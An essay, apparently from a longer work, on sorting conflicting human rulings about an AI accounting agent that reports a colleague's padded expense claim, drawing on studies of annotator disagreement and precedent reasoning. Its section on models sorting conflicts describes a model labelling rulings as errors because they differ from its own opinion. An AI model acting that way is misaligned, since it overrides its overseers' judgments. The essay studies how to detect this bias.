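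McGrath also treats being an outlier as a reason not to regard someone as an equal. If nine out of ten judges approved of the report, this would count against the one who condemned it, even if nobody could find a mistake in the condemnation. The majority's view is some evidence about who is right if the nine judged independently. But being outvoted doesn't make the tenth judge's ruling an error.

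None of the three possibilities implies tolerance without a further premise about how to treat people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* distinguishes the factual claim that societies disagree deeply, claims about whether moral judgments are true, and claims about what people should do. A company might think no answer is right and still impose one to keep its agents consistent. Another company might be sure of the answer but tolerate dissent because it thinks nobody should override a competent judge without a reason the judge could accept.

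### Disputes over words

Suppose the condemning judge says the agent spied on the employee, and the approving judge denies it. They agree that the agent compared the claim with a receipt while reconciling the accounts, and that nobody asked it to look for misconduct. If one judge calls any unrequested check on a colleague "spying" and the other uses the word only for secret surveillance, both statements may be true. The curator can ask both judges to explain their rulings without using the word. If they then agree about what the agent should have done, the dispute was only about the word.

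People often still disagree after errors and differences in context have been ruled out. The philosopher Richard Hare imagined communities that all use the word "good" to commend, but apply it to very different people and actions, by criteria that hardly overlap. If the word stands for a different property in each community, they would seem to mean different things rather than disagree. Hare thought that they would really disagree, and concluded that moral disagreement is a clash of commands, not of beliefs.

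People who use a word in different senses can still have a real disagreement, because they may disagree about what the word *should* mean. Philosophers call this *metalinguistic negotiation*. *Disagreement and the Semantics* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) examines the inference, common among philosophers, that people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words. If company policy forbids spying, the two judges may use "spying" in different senses and still have a real dispute, one a dictionary could not settle, about which checks the policy ought to forbid. Sudarshan uses the same idea to explain how people with very different worldviews can really disagree about what justice requires.

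Critics reply that this may only move the problem, since people could also mean different things by "should". For a curator, the lesson is that defining a word may not resolve the disagreement. If the company defines spying as secret surveillance, both judges may agree that the agent did not spy. But the judge who condemned the agent may still think that agents should leave colleagues' expenses alone, and the definition would hide that disagreement.

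### What survives a discussion

People can't reach ideal conditions, but a good discussion brings them closer. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements people resolve by talking. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. Some decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic, though sarcasm has no agreed definition. Others decided whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a task with official guidelines.

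Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then formed groups of three that were split two against one on the label. Each group discussed the case by chat in two rounds, an hour apart. Afterwards, workers gave their final answers individually and could choose "irresolvable" instead of a label. They also said what they thought had caused the disagreement. A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

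Of 418 groups, 308 stayed active enough to analyse. In 102 of these, one member had dropped out, leaving two people who disagreed. The paper doesn't report the overall share of cases resolved, but it estimates how several factors affected the odds of resolution, holding the others constant.

| Factor | Odds of resolving the case |
|---|---|
| Everyone calls the case subjective, compared with no one | 88% lower |
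| Everyone blames a fuzzy definition, compared with no one | 77% lower |
| Everyone blames contradictory evidence, compared with no one | 77% lower |
| Two people against one, compared with one against one | 49% lower |

Blaming missing context did not significantly reduce a group's odds of resolving its dispute. Where the researchers knew the right answer, groups that blamed missing context were also more likely to agree on that answer. This fits the idea behind defusing explanations, that disagreements over missing facts are easier to settle than disagreements over taste or definitions. But workers gave their explanations after the argument, and some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to persuade anyone. The type of task was a poor guide to whether a dispute could be resolved. After adjustment for the other factors, groups resolved disputes about sarcasm at least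 as easily as disputes about where people had lived or died.

The discussions also seem to have worked because workers exchanged reasons. On 25 sentences with known answers, workers who discussed the cases became significantly more accurate. Smaller groups of workers who only reconsidered their answers, or who saw how others had voted but could not talk to them, showed no detectable improvement.

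Schaekermann and colleagues found little sign that minorities simply gave in. Groups split two against one were about as likely to adopt the majority's label as not. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the groups that did not adopt it include those that never agreed as well as those the dissenter won over. The researchers had also promised workers a bonus if the whole group gave the answer that experts considered correct (which could be "irresolvable"), so everyone had a reason to seek agreement.

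A disagreement that survives such a discussion is more likely to be about values, but only if people really discussed it. Some workers complained that their groups had given one-word replies. A curator should therefore keep the transcript and check that each judge responded to the other's best reason. If the condemning judge never answered the point that someone else has to pay for padded claims, the discussion hasn't shown that the disagreement would survive that argument.

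### Evidence from other rulings and from the opponent

A value should affect more than one ruling. If loyalty to coworkers explains why a judge condemned the report, that judge should also object when an agent reports a coworker for arriving late, and object less when it reports an outside supplier's inflated invoice. A judge who condemns the supplier report just as strongly probably has some other reason, such as a dislike of agents that act without being asked.

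The curator can test a judge's impartiality by changing who gains and loses, for example by asking whether the judge would still condemn the report if the employee were a stranger, or if the missing money came out of the judge's own bonus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral psychology takes impartiality to mean roughly a willingness to apply a judgment to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances.

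The case for a southern culture of honour is stronger because the same attitude appears in different kinds of evidence. Besides the letters and the hormone tests, surveys found that white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" after various affronts, and southern laws gave people more freedom to use violence in self-defence. The employers' replies about the vehicle thief also showed that southerners were not simply more forgiving of crime.

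Coherent rulings don't always reflect a reasonable difference in values. A judge whose email program always cuts off long addresses will be consistent, and so will a fanatic who puts loyalty above everything else. One ruling that doesn't fit the pattern is also not enough to dismiss a value that explains the rest, since ordinary people reverse a fair number of their moral rulings within a week.

The curator can also ask each judge whether the other's reason counts for anything. If the approving judge says that loyalty matters but honest accounts matter more, and the condemning judge says the reverse, they are weighing the same considerations differently, as Barry and Nora do. This is about the clearest evidence there is of a reasonable value disagreement, because each judge accepts that the other's reason counts for something.

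Sometimes a judge will see no reason in what the other says. Suppose one judge condemns the report because the agent sent it on a Friday. If that judge then explains that Friday is the employee's day of prayer, the curator has found a missing fact. In other cases the curator will find no such explanation, but the reason may still only be unfamiliar. Many people who grew up outside a culture of honour would not see an insult as a reason for violence. If a reason had to be one they recognised, the values of any small group could fail the test.

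### Who decides what is reasonable?

All this evidence points to a difference in values only by ruling out other explanations, so the diagnosis depends on how well the company has searched for them. Suppose that half of a company's conflicts come from errors or missing facts, and that its checks find 80% of these. Of every 100 conflicts, 60 will remain after the checks, and 10 of those (about 17%) will still come from an error or a missing fact. If the checks find only 40%, that share rises to about 38%. A company could estimate how good its checks are by planting misreadings in some logs and counting how many are caught, although it would learn little about the kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

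There may also be mistakes that nobody alive can detect. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it too early to give up on agreement in ethics, because people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a relatively short time. A new argument might later persuade one of the two judges. Curators cannot rule this out, so they should keep a record of value disagreement open to revision.

A deeper objection is that the checks themselves depend on values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement warns that philosophers have not settled which influences on moral judgment count as shortcomings, so confident estimates of how much disagreement is fundamental may be premature. Many regard emotion as a distortion, for example, but others think it can help people see what matters, and choosing between these views requires a normative assumption. If a judge condemned the report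 after feeling sorry for the employee, the first view suggests asking for a new, calmer ruling, while the second suggests that the judge noticed something the others missed.

Calling a view reasonable says more than that its holder made no mistake. In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls treats a variety of conflicting reasonable doctrines as a basic feature of democracy, but he rejects as unreasonable those that conflict with reciprocity. Reciprocity roughly requires people to offer each other terms that they think others could accept as free and equal citizens. A person could know every fact, reason perfectly and still refuse to offer such terms. Rawls's criterion is attractive, but it is a moral standard, and the people it excludes would not accept it.

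A judge could read the log correctly, rule the same way in every similar case, and still hold that agents should never report senior staff, because rank deserves protection. The judge would apply this principle even to a manager they disliked. Other judges might understand the reason and find it repugnant. The company cannot settle whether to tolerate this ruling by learning more about the case. If it excludes the ruling, it should record that it rejects the value. Calling the ruling an error would be false, since the judge would never withdraw it.

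## What kinds of conflict occur in feedback on AI, and can models sort them?

Questioning judges again, exchanging their cases and letting them argue all take time, so a company with thousands of conflicting rulings would like to know which explanations are common and whether a language model could do some of the sorting. Most evidence on frequency comes from people comparing chatbots' answers, a rather different task from ruling on an agent's conduct.

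### What divides annotators

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of such comparisons. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores into preferences. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

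To find out why, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each collection and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each, often giving a pair more than one cause. They did not sort the causes into error, context difference and value disagreement, but most can be matched to these categories at least roughly.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Closest explanation |
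|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Missing context |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Taste |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Missing context or taste |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Values, or beliefs about risk |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | Error or taste |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Values, or beliefs about risk |
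| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% | Values or taste |
| Faults in an answer | 14% | 24% | Error or values |

Conflicts over unclear requests come closest to a context difference. One user asked the AI to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the AI introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Which is better depends on what the user wanted, and that isn't recorded. But the annotators are judging the same case, so no difference in context explains their conflict. They have guessed differently about what the user wanted, and the remedy is to ask the user.

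Matters of taste fit none of the three explanations well. Someone who prefers a 53-word answer about gold and silver necklaces to a 356-word one hasn't made a mistake, and may know everything relevant about the user. Tolerance is the right response, but hardly anyone's principles are at stake, and an AI can please both annotators by giving each the length they like. The accounting agent can't satisfy both sides this way, because it either reports the padded claim or doesn't.

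The last category in the table combines two explanations. One answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, for a problem it doesn't solve. An annotator who missed this probably made an error, but another may have noticed it and still preferred the answer for its other qualities.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a later review of this field, says that over 30% of the examples contain disagreement and that fewer than 25% of these cases are pure annotation error. Both figures need checking against the original. The 30% figure is right for the two collections together, which average about 31%, but not for HelpSteer2 alone.

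The 25% figure is less secure, because Zhang and colleagues never measured annotators' mistakes. They report that factors such as complexity, length or an unclear request influenced over 75% of the disagreements, which leaves less than 25% for everything else. Their category for errors covers faults in the AI's answers, and they have no category for an annotator who misread something or clicked the wrong button. An annotator who skimmed the longer answer could easily be recorded as preferring short ones. The study gives good reason to think that many disagreements have sensible causes, but it doesn't give a firm figure for error.

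Any such figure also depends on the task and on what counts as an error. HelpSteer2 had no disagreements over safety refusals, while MultiPref took some of its prompts from a dataset designed to test harmlessness. The VariErr annotators withdrew about 15% of their own labels on review, while *Beyond Consensus* cites research in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks. These percentages measure different things, and neither would carry over to rulings on AI agents.

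### Noise, signal and their sources

If frequencies vary so much with the task, the task may indicate what a disagreement means. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide disagreement into *noise*, unwanted variation that hides the true label, and *signal*, which arises when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. If two people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, both answers may be worth keeping. Identifying what an image shows falls between the two.

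They also warn against defining a concept so exactly that everyone has to agree. Researchers at UCLA once defined television violence this way. Their annotators agreed well, but the home-video show *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A company could get similar results by rewriting its instructions until nobody disagreed about the expense claims.

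Classifying whole tasks as objective or subjective is too coarse for rulings on conduct, because a single ruling usually combines several claims. Whether the message went only to the manager is an objective question, like the number of Susans, but how much loyalty to a coworker matters is subjective. Kraus and Kroll acknowledge that subjective tasks contain noise too. A curator would do better to classify each claim within a ruling than to treat all moral judgment as subjective and keep every ruling.

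*Beyond Consensus* instead sorts disagreement by source, into data, task and annotator factors. A log that omits company policy is a data factor, and a form that allows only "approve" or "condemn" is a task factor. Annotator factors include both moral values and carelessness, so knowing that a conflict comes from the annotators isn't enough to decide whether to correct or tolerate it.

The survey also separates systematic variation, which software can learn to predict, from random variation. This distinction doesn't separate values from errors, since a shared misreading is systematic and a judge who finds a case evenly balanced may vary at random. According to the survey, existing statistical models account less for data and task factors than for annotators. They are therefore likely to miss the factors most relevant to context differences.

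### Conflicts that the form creates

Some conflicts appear only because people had to choose a single answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three AI answers separately. Three participants judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers each had the support of at least two people. If participants had been forced to pick one answer, people who accepted the same two could have picked different ones and appeared to disagree.

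The percentage is less striking than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The study is stronger evidence that people often find several answers acceptable than that particular answers had solid support.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out what it takes to recognise such cases. Suppose many people each choose once between two options, anonymously, and split evenly. They may belong to two firm camps, they may all be wavering, or they may all think the options equal and pick one because the form requires a choice. The choices look the same in all three situations, so collecting more of them doesn't help tell the situations apart, but two changes to the form do.

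| Situation | The same person is asked twice | The form allows "no preference" |
|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | Gives the same answer | Nobody uses it |
| Everyone wavers | Changes answer half the time | Nobody uses it |
| Everyone sees a tie | Changes answer half the time | Everyone uses it |

Real data will usually be a mixture. The researchers prove that the stable part of the disagreement, which they call τ, is

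τ = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves).

If two people disagree 50% of the time and one person asked twice gives different answers 10% of the time, τ is 0.8. A τ of 1 would mean an even split between people who never change their answers. The formula assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, so a judge who wants to appear consistent will seem more settled in their view than they are.

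Saravanan and colleagues add that a stable disagreement need not reflect a meaningful difference in outlook. But repeating questions and offering a "no preference" option can remove the conflicts in which nobody holds a settled view, which leaves fewer to check for errors and value disagreements.

Many ratings may need to be removed because the rater had no opinion on the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call such answers *non-attitudes*, a term from survey research. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbots' answers, they found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the person had made up on the spot. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on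 three occasions. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings overall.

They also used ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people judged how harmful 150 prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

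A non-attitude fits none of the three explanations, because there is no considered ruling to correct and no value to tolerate. Removing inconsistent annotators to discard non-attitudes can change the overall results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so filtering them out would also remove much of the more permissive opinion, some of which may be sincere. Discarding only the answers on which people contradict themselves would be safer than discarding everything those people said.

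### Can models find other people's errors?

People would still need a long time to investigate the conflicts that remain after these filters. *EVADE* tests whether language models could replace the VariErr annotators in explaining labels and reviewing the explanations. The researchers gave four models the same 500 items. For each possible label, a model wrote every distinct explanation it could generate, then scored each one from 0 to 1 for how well it supported the label. If all the explanations for a label scored below a threshold, the label counted as an error.

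The models gave reasons for nearly all three labels on every item, whereas people had usually given reasons for one or two. When the models scored explanations one at a time, their average score was between 0.71 and 0.85. Scores fell when a model scored competing explanations for the same item together, which suggests that a model should consider the case for each side before judging a ruling mistaken.

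The researchers then checked whether the models gave their lowest scores to labels that the human annotators had withdrawn. In the best arrangement, Llama 3.3 70B read explanations from all four models, and annotators had withdrawn 31 of the 100 labels it rated lowest. That is about twice as many as expected by chance, but well below the 47 that human peers found. The two smallest models did little better than chance in most arrangements.

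Using the large models to clean training data gave a more favourable result. The researchers removed suspected errors from the human labels, trained two small language models on the rest, and tested how well these predicted the labels that 100 crowdworkers gave to new items. Removing the labels that people had withdrawn made predictions worse. Removing those the large models rejected improved the F1 score, a measure of how often the predicted label was right, in all 24 comparisons, but in 23 of them it worsened predictions of how the workers' opinions divided.

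This is roughly what one would expect if the models had removed minority views along with mistakes, but it doesn't prove that they did, because removing any labels makes the remaining opinions look more uniform. Better predictions of the crowd's label don't prove that the models found errors either, since the crowd makes mistakes too.

In a related task, *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) uses two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to judge whether apparent failures by AI systems that interpret images were genuine errors or came from bad or ambiguous annotation. Three of the researchers judged 127 of the same questions. GPT-5.4's judgments matched the researchers' majority view on 88.2% of them and Claude Opus 4.6's on 84.3%, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

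These scores are less impressive than they sound. The majority called 107 of the 127 failures genuine, so a program that always gave that answer would also have scored 84.3%. The models attributed the failure to the annotation in only 2.6% and 10.5% of cases, compared with 15.7% for people. Some of the gap may come from the sample, which overrepresented questions that a model had flagged. Still, a model that rarely finds fault with the answer key could be a poor choice for rulings on conduct, because it might treat the majority's verdict as the key and every dissent as a mistake.

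### Predicting the majority, the split and the reason

Companies more often use models to predict what people will prefer than to explain why they differ. A model can predict preferences well without identifying which cases are contested. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave much the same difference in scores to pairs of answers on which people disagreed as to pairs on which they agreed. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a divided pair as more contested than an agreed one, which guessing would do half the time. Standard models did so 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 55% to 65% for versions that estimated a spread of scores for each answer.

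Language models used as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, a model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people were divided and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. When people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who relied on the judge would conclude that refusing was worse, even though people disagreed.

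Those models are now old, and newer ones have had mixed results. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of annotators would apply a label, such as "hate speech", to a text. Asking for the share directly almost always worked better than collecting ten answers from the model and counting them. On highly contested texts, models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer beat ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Ordinary chat models usually improved when told to reason step by step, so the trouble seems to come from training on single right answers rather than from reasoning itself.

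How to interpret other results depends on how the models were asked. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, about the emotion in 2,000 online comments, collecting 40 answers per comment from each model. They compared how varied a model's answers were with how varied people's were. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24, where 1 would mean that the model was most uncertain exactly where people were most divided. A much smaller model trained on human labels reached 0.47.

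The large models might have done better if asked directly how people's labels would split. The measure of that split was also rough, because only three to five people had labelled each comment, but the small model faced the same difficulty and did twice as well. All the models did fairly well on emotions that people express in plain words, such as gratitude, and poorly on ones that depend on context, such as approval. That is discouraging for rulings on agents, because those rulings often depend on facts missing from the log.

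A model's own choices are an even worse guide to how people disagree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas from earlier research in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. People chose against the majority 17.3% of the time, while eight models, each asked repeatedly, gave their own less common answer between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. The models seldom chose to flip a coin when they had that option. Training on the decisions of 132 people made models choose the coin flip more often, but over 60% of those answers were to dilemmas on which the person had decided, and the models missed over 75% of the cases in which the person was undecided.

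One model isn't a population, and a single person asked 60 times would also vary less than 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital or company would consult one model repeatedly, so its range of answers matters. This is a good argument against replacing a panel of judges with a model, but it doesn't show whether the same model could predict a split if asked how a panel would vote.

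Comparing several models may be an easy way to flag contested cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models disagreed with each other far more on texts that also divided people. Disagreement between models doesn't show why a case is contested, because a confusing log and a real clash of values could both cause it.

Even correct predictions can rest on the wrong reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 moral scenarios to people and models and asked both for a verdict, and usually for a reason from a fixed list. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of verdicts. In one scenario, a driver says they needn't pay a toll because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant,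 while every model called it morally wrong. Across the scenarios about duties and excuses, people's most common objection was also that the excuse was irrelevant, whereas the three models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

People didn't agree much about reasons either. On everyday wrongs, the moral principles that two people chose overlapped by 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between a person and a model was modestly lower, at 0.35. The three leading models overlapped with each other by 0.69, so if they all explain a conflict the same way, that is much weaker support for the explanation than three independent opinions would be.

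Mistaking a judge's reason matters more for sorting conflicts than for predicting verdicts. Suppose a judge condemns the agent's report because the firm had promised employees not to use their receipts to discipline them. Machidon and colleagues found that, when judging duties, models cited promises less often than people did and harm more often. A model that attributed the condemnation to harm would give the curator no reason to check for a promise, and the curator might record a value disagreement when the conflict came from the firms' different commitments.

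### When a model sorts by its own opinion

None of these studies had a model sort conflicting moral rulings into error, context difference and value disagreement, and the best current models may do this better than the models tested would. A stronger model could still have the most damaging bias, which is to label a ruling mistaken because it differs from the model's own. If a model's own ruling is that the accounting agent was right to report the claim, it may accept an unexplained approval but attribute the condemnation to the judge's failure to consider who pays for fraud.

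Judges' reviews of their own rulings can be used to detect this. Judges first rule again on their old cases without seeing the model's assessments of them. Without seeing these reviews, the model labels which of the original rulings were errors. In a separate session, it gives its own verdict on every case without seeing any human rulings. Suppose the results for 200 rulings are as follows.

| On review, the judge | Model shares the judge's verdict | Model has the opposite verdict |
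|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the ruling | Flags 8 of 10 | Flags 18 of 20 |
| Stands by the ruling | Flags 5 of 90 | Flags 32 of 80 |

The model flags more of the rulings it disagrees with, which is reasonable because more of those were mistakes. The warning sign is in the bottom row, which covers rulings the judges stood by. The model wrongly flagged 6% of those it agreed with and 40% of those it disagreed with. Its overall accuracy is about 80%, lower than the 85% it would get by never flagging anything.

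A few planted mistakes would make the test stricter. For example, one log could show a judge condemning a report after mistaking the manager's address for a mailing list, and another could show a judge approving of a report after making the opposite mistake. An impartial model should catch both. If it catches only the mistake that led to a condemnation, it is probably biased in the agent's favor.

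Some apparent false alarms will turn out to be right, because judges can repeat a misreading with complete confidence. The curator can identify these by asking the model to quote the line in the log that contradicts the judge. Anyone can check a quoted line, such as one with the manager's address. If the model's answer is only that the judge undervalues honesty, that is an opinion about the case and doesn't identify an error.

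For mistakes of fact, the curator can remove most of the temptation by hiding the verdict. A model can check the statement "the whole department received the message" against the log without seeing the verdict. Hiding the verdict doesn't work for overlooked considerations, because the model has to decide what the judge should have considered, and that depends partly on what the model treats as important.

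## What should an AI do while rulings still conflict?

Questioning judges, exchanging their cases and testing a proposed distinction can take weeks, and in the meantime agents keep finding padded expense claims. An AI guided by past rulings therefore needs a way to respond to a conflict before anyone has explained it, and a way to decide new cases from rulings that contradict each other.

### Acting on an uncertain diagnosis

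The most likely explanation isn't always the best one to act on, because some wrong responses do more harm than others. In an invented example, one judge approved of an agent's report at a firm with a written duty to report, and another condemned a similar report at a firm without one, but gave no reason. The duty may explain the conflict, but nobody has tested this. The AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the condemnation was an error, a 20% chance of a context difference and a 30% chance of a value disagreement. The table gives the loss from each response under each explanation, in arbitrary units.

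| Response | Error (50%) | Context difference (20%) | Value disagreement (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: override the condemnation | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Distinction: record the duty as the difference | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Tolerance: accept both rulings | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.6 |

The expected loss from correction is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8. Error is the most likely explanation, but correction is still the worst of the three responses because overriding a sound ruling causes such a large loss. Distinction is the best response because its loss is never more than 3, even though a context difference is the least likely explanation.

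These conclusions depend on numbers that somebody has to choose. If the penalty for recording a false exception were more than 4 instead of 3, tolerance would be best. If the probability of error rose to 60% and the other two probabilities fell in proportion, correction would be slightly better than the other options. An AI that is slightly too ready to blame error, perhaps because it disagrees with the judge, could therefore override a ruling it should have kept.

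### When is a question worth its cost?

The AI could also ask for more information before responding. Decision theorists measure the *value of information* by how much it is expected to improve the decision. In the example, the AI expects to lose 2.1 if it acts now, so even a complete and certain diagnosis would be worth at most 2.1. The next table shows the value of a reliable answer to each of three narrower questions.

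| Question | Expected loss after the answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Was the condemnation an error? | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Do the judges' values differ? | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Does the duty explain the conflict? | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Half the time, the answer to the first question will be yes, and the AI can correct the ruling at no loss. Otherwise, the chances of a context difference and a value disagreement become 40% and 60%, and the AI can expect to lose 1.2 whether it distinguishes or tolerates. Its overall expected loss is therefore 0.6.

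Asking about the duty would help little. If the answer is yes, the AI would respond as it would have anyway. If the answer is no, correction would become the best response, but the AI would still expect to lose 2.25.

Real answers are less reliable. Suppose judges withdraw 80% of their mistaken rulings on review, but also 10% of their sound ones. Asking the judge to rule again would then be worth about 1.0 instead of 1.5. If the judge's time is worth 0.5 on the same scale, the AI should still ask, but it should not give up 0.5 to find out about the duty.

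Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this rule into language models. Before acting, the model estimates how likely each possible state of affairs is, simulates the answers to each question it could ask, and updates the probabilities for each answer. It then asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts once no question is worth asking. The researchers tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Without tuning, it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although they had tuned the alternatives to each task.

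The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was higher. In one test, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the zero a model would have scored by asking nothing. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals. Diagnosing a conflict between rulings is probably more like medicine in this respect, and the possible explanations are harder to check afterwards.

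The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed a piece of information from 84 agent tasks and supplied it at different points in the work. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it after 70% of the work made no difference. Learning a missing rule, the closest match to an unknown reporting policy, stayed useful for longer. On a set of programming tasks, supplying the rule early raised success from 56% to 81%, and supplying it near the end raised success to 68%.

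An agent can't take back a message that the manager has read, so an agent that finds a padded claim should ask about the firm's policy before it sends anything. It can ask in general terms, without naming the employee. Gulati and colleagues found that models didn't time their questions well, though newer models may do better. When free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the task, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

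### Deciding new cases from contradictory precedents

New cases keep arriving while the old conflict is unresolved. The original reason model can't guide these decisions, because it requires courts to keep the case base consistent, and no decision can do that once the case base contains a contradiction. Canavotto studied a weaker rule, suggested by Horty, that permits any decision that adds no *new* inconsistency. If inc(Γ) is the set of pairs of reasons that the case base Γ ranks in both orders, a court may add a decision c whenever inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

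Her example concerns people who have moved abroad and want to stop paying income tax in their home country.

| Person | Factors for the home country | Factors for the person | Winner and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. A | Only one month abroad | Permanent job abroad | Home country, because of the short stay |
| Mrs. B | Only one month abroad | Permanent job and bank account abroad | Mrs. B, because of the job |
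| Mr. C | Only one month abroad, house at home | Permanent job abroad | Not yet decided |

The first two rulings contradict each other, because Mr. A's ranks the short stay above the job and Mrs. B's ranks the job above the short stay. Even so, the court must decide against Mr. C, because a ruling in his favour would add a new contradiction. It would rank the job above the short stay and the house together, but in Mr. A's case the short stay alone outweighed a job. Mrs. B's case doesn't help Mr. C, because she had no house at home. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) describes a method for explaining such results, which picks out the house as the main reason.

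Without the house, Mr. C's case would involve only the short stay and the job, which the precedents already rank both ways. Either outcome would repeat the existing contradiction without adding a new one, so the court could decide for either side.

Canavotto proved that the rule never forbids both outcomes, and so never imposes contradictory duties. Suppose the rule forbids a decision for one side, even if the court relies on every factor in that side's favour. Then there must be a precedent in which all those factors were present but the other side won, for a reason that is also present now. Deciding for the other side would only repeat what that precedent already implies, so it can't add an inconsistency.

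The rule works the same way for agents that report fraud. Suppose one judge approved of reporting a $40,000 fraud because the sum was large, and another condemned such a report because nobody had asked for it. At a third firm, which has a written duty to report, an agent reports a large fraud without being asked. A system that follows Canavotto's rule must approve because of the duty, just as the house decided Mr. C's case. The approving judge thought a large sum was enough by itself, and the condemning judge never ruled on a case with a duty.

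The rule's result is only as sound as the rulings behind it. If the approving judge had misread the log, the obligation to approve in the third case would rest on a mistake. The rule stops a contradiction from spreading but doesn't identify its cause.

When both outcomes are permissible but each contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that contradicts fewer precedents than the alternative and is supported by at least as many. This is sensible if the precedents are independent. But if one judge supplied most of them, counting them would lead the AI to adopt that judge's habits as policy.

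### Court rank, date and overlooked authority

Courts have other ways to settle conflicts between precedents. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) models a system based on the civil courts of England and Wales, in which higher courts bind lower ones. A precedent loses its force if a court with the power to overrule it does so, and it can also lose its force if the court that made it overlooked a binding authority (a decision *per incuriam*). If the remaining precedents still conflict, the most recent decision of the highest court prevails.

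In their example, the Supreme Court reverses its own earlier ruling and decides for a defendant. The Court of Appeal then decides a similar case for the plaintiff, contrary to the Supreme Court's new ruling. In a later case, the Court of Appeal treats its own decision as per incuriam, meaning that it overlooked binding authority, and finds for the defendant. The High Court, which ranks below both, then faces a similar case. It can't disregard either Court of Appeal decision, because a lower court may not ignore a higher court's decision even if that decision overlooked authority. It follows the more recent of the two, so the defendant wins.

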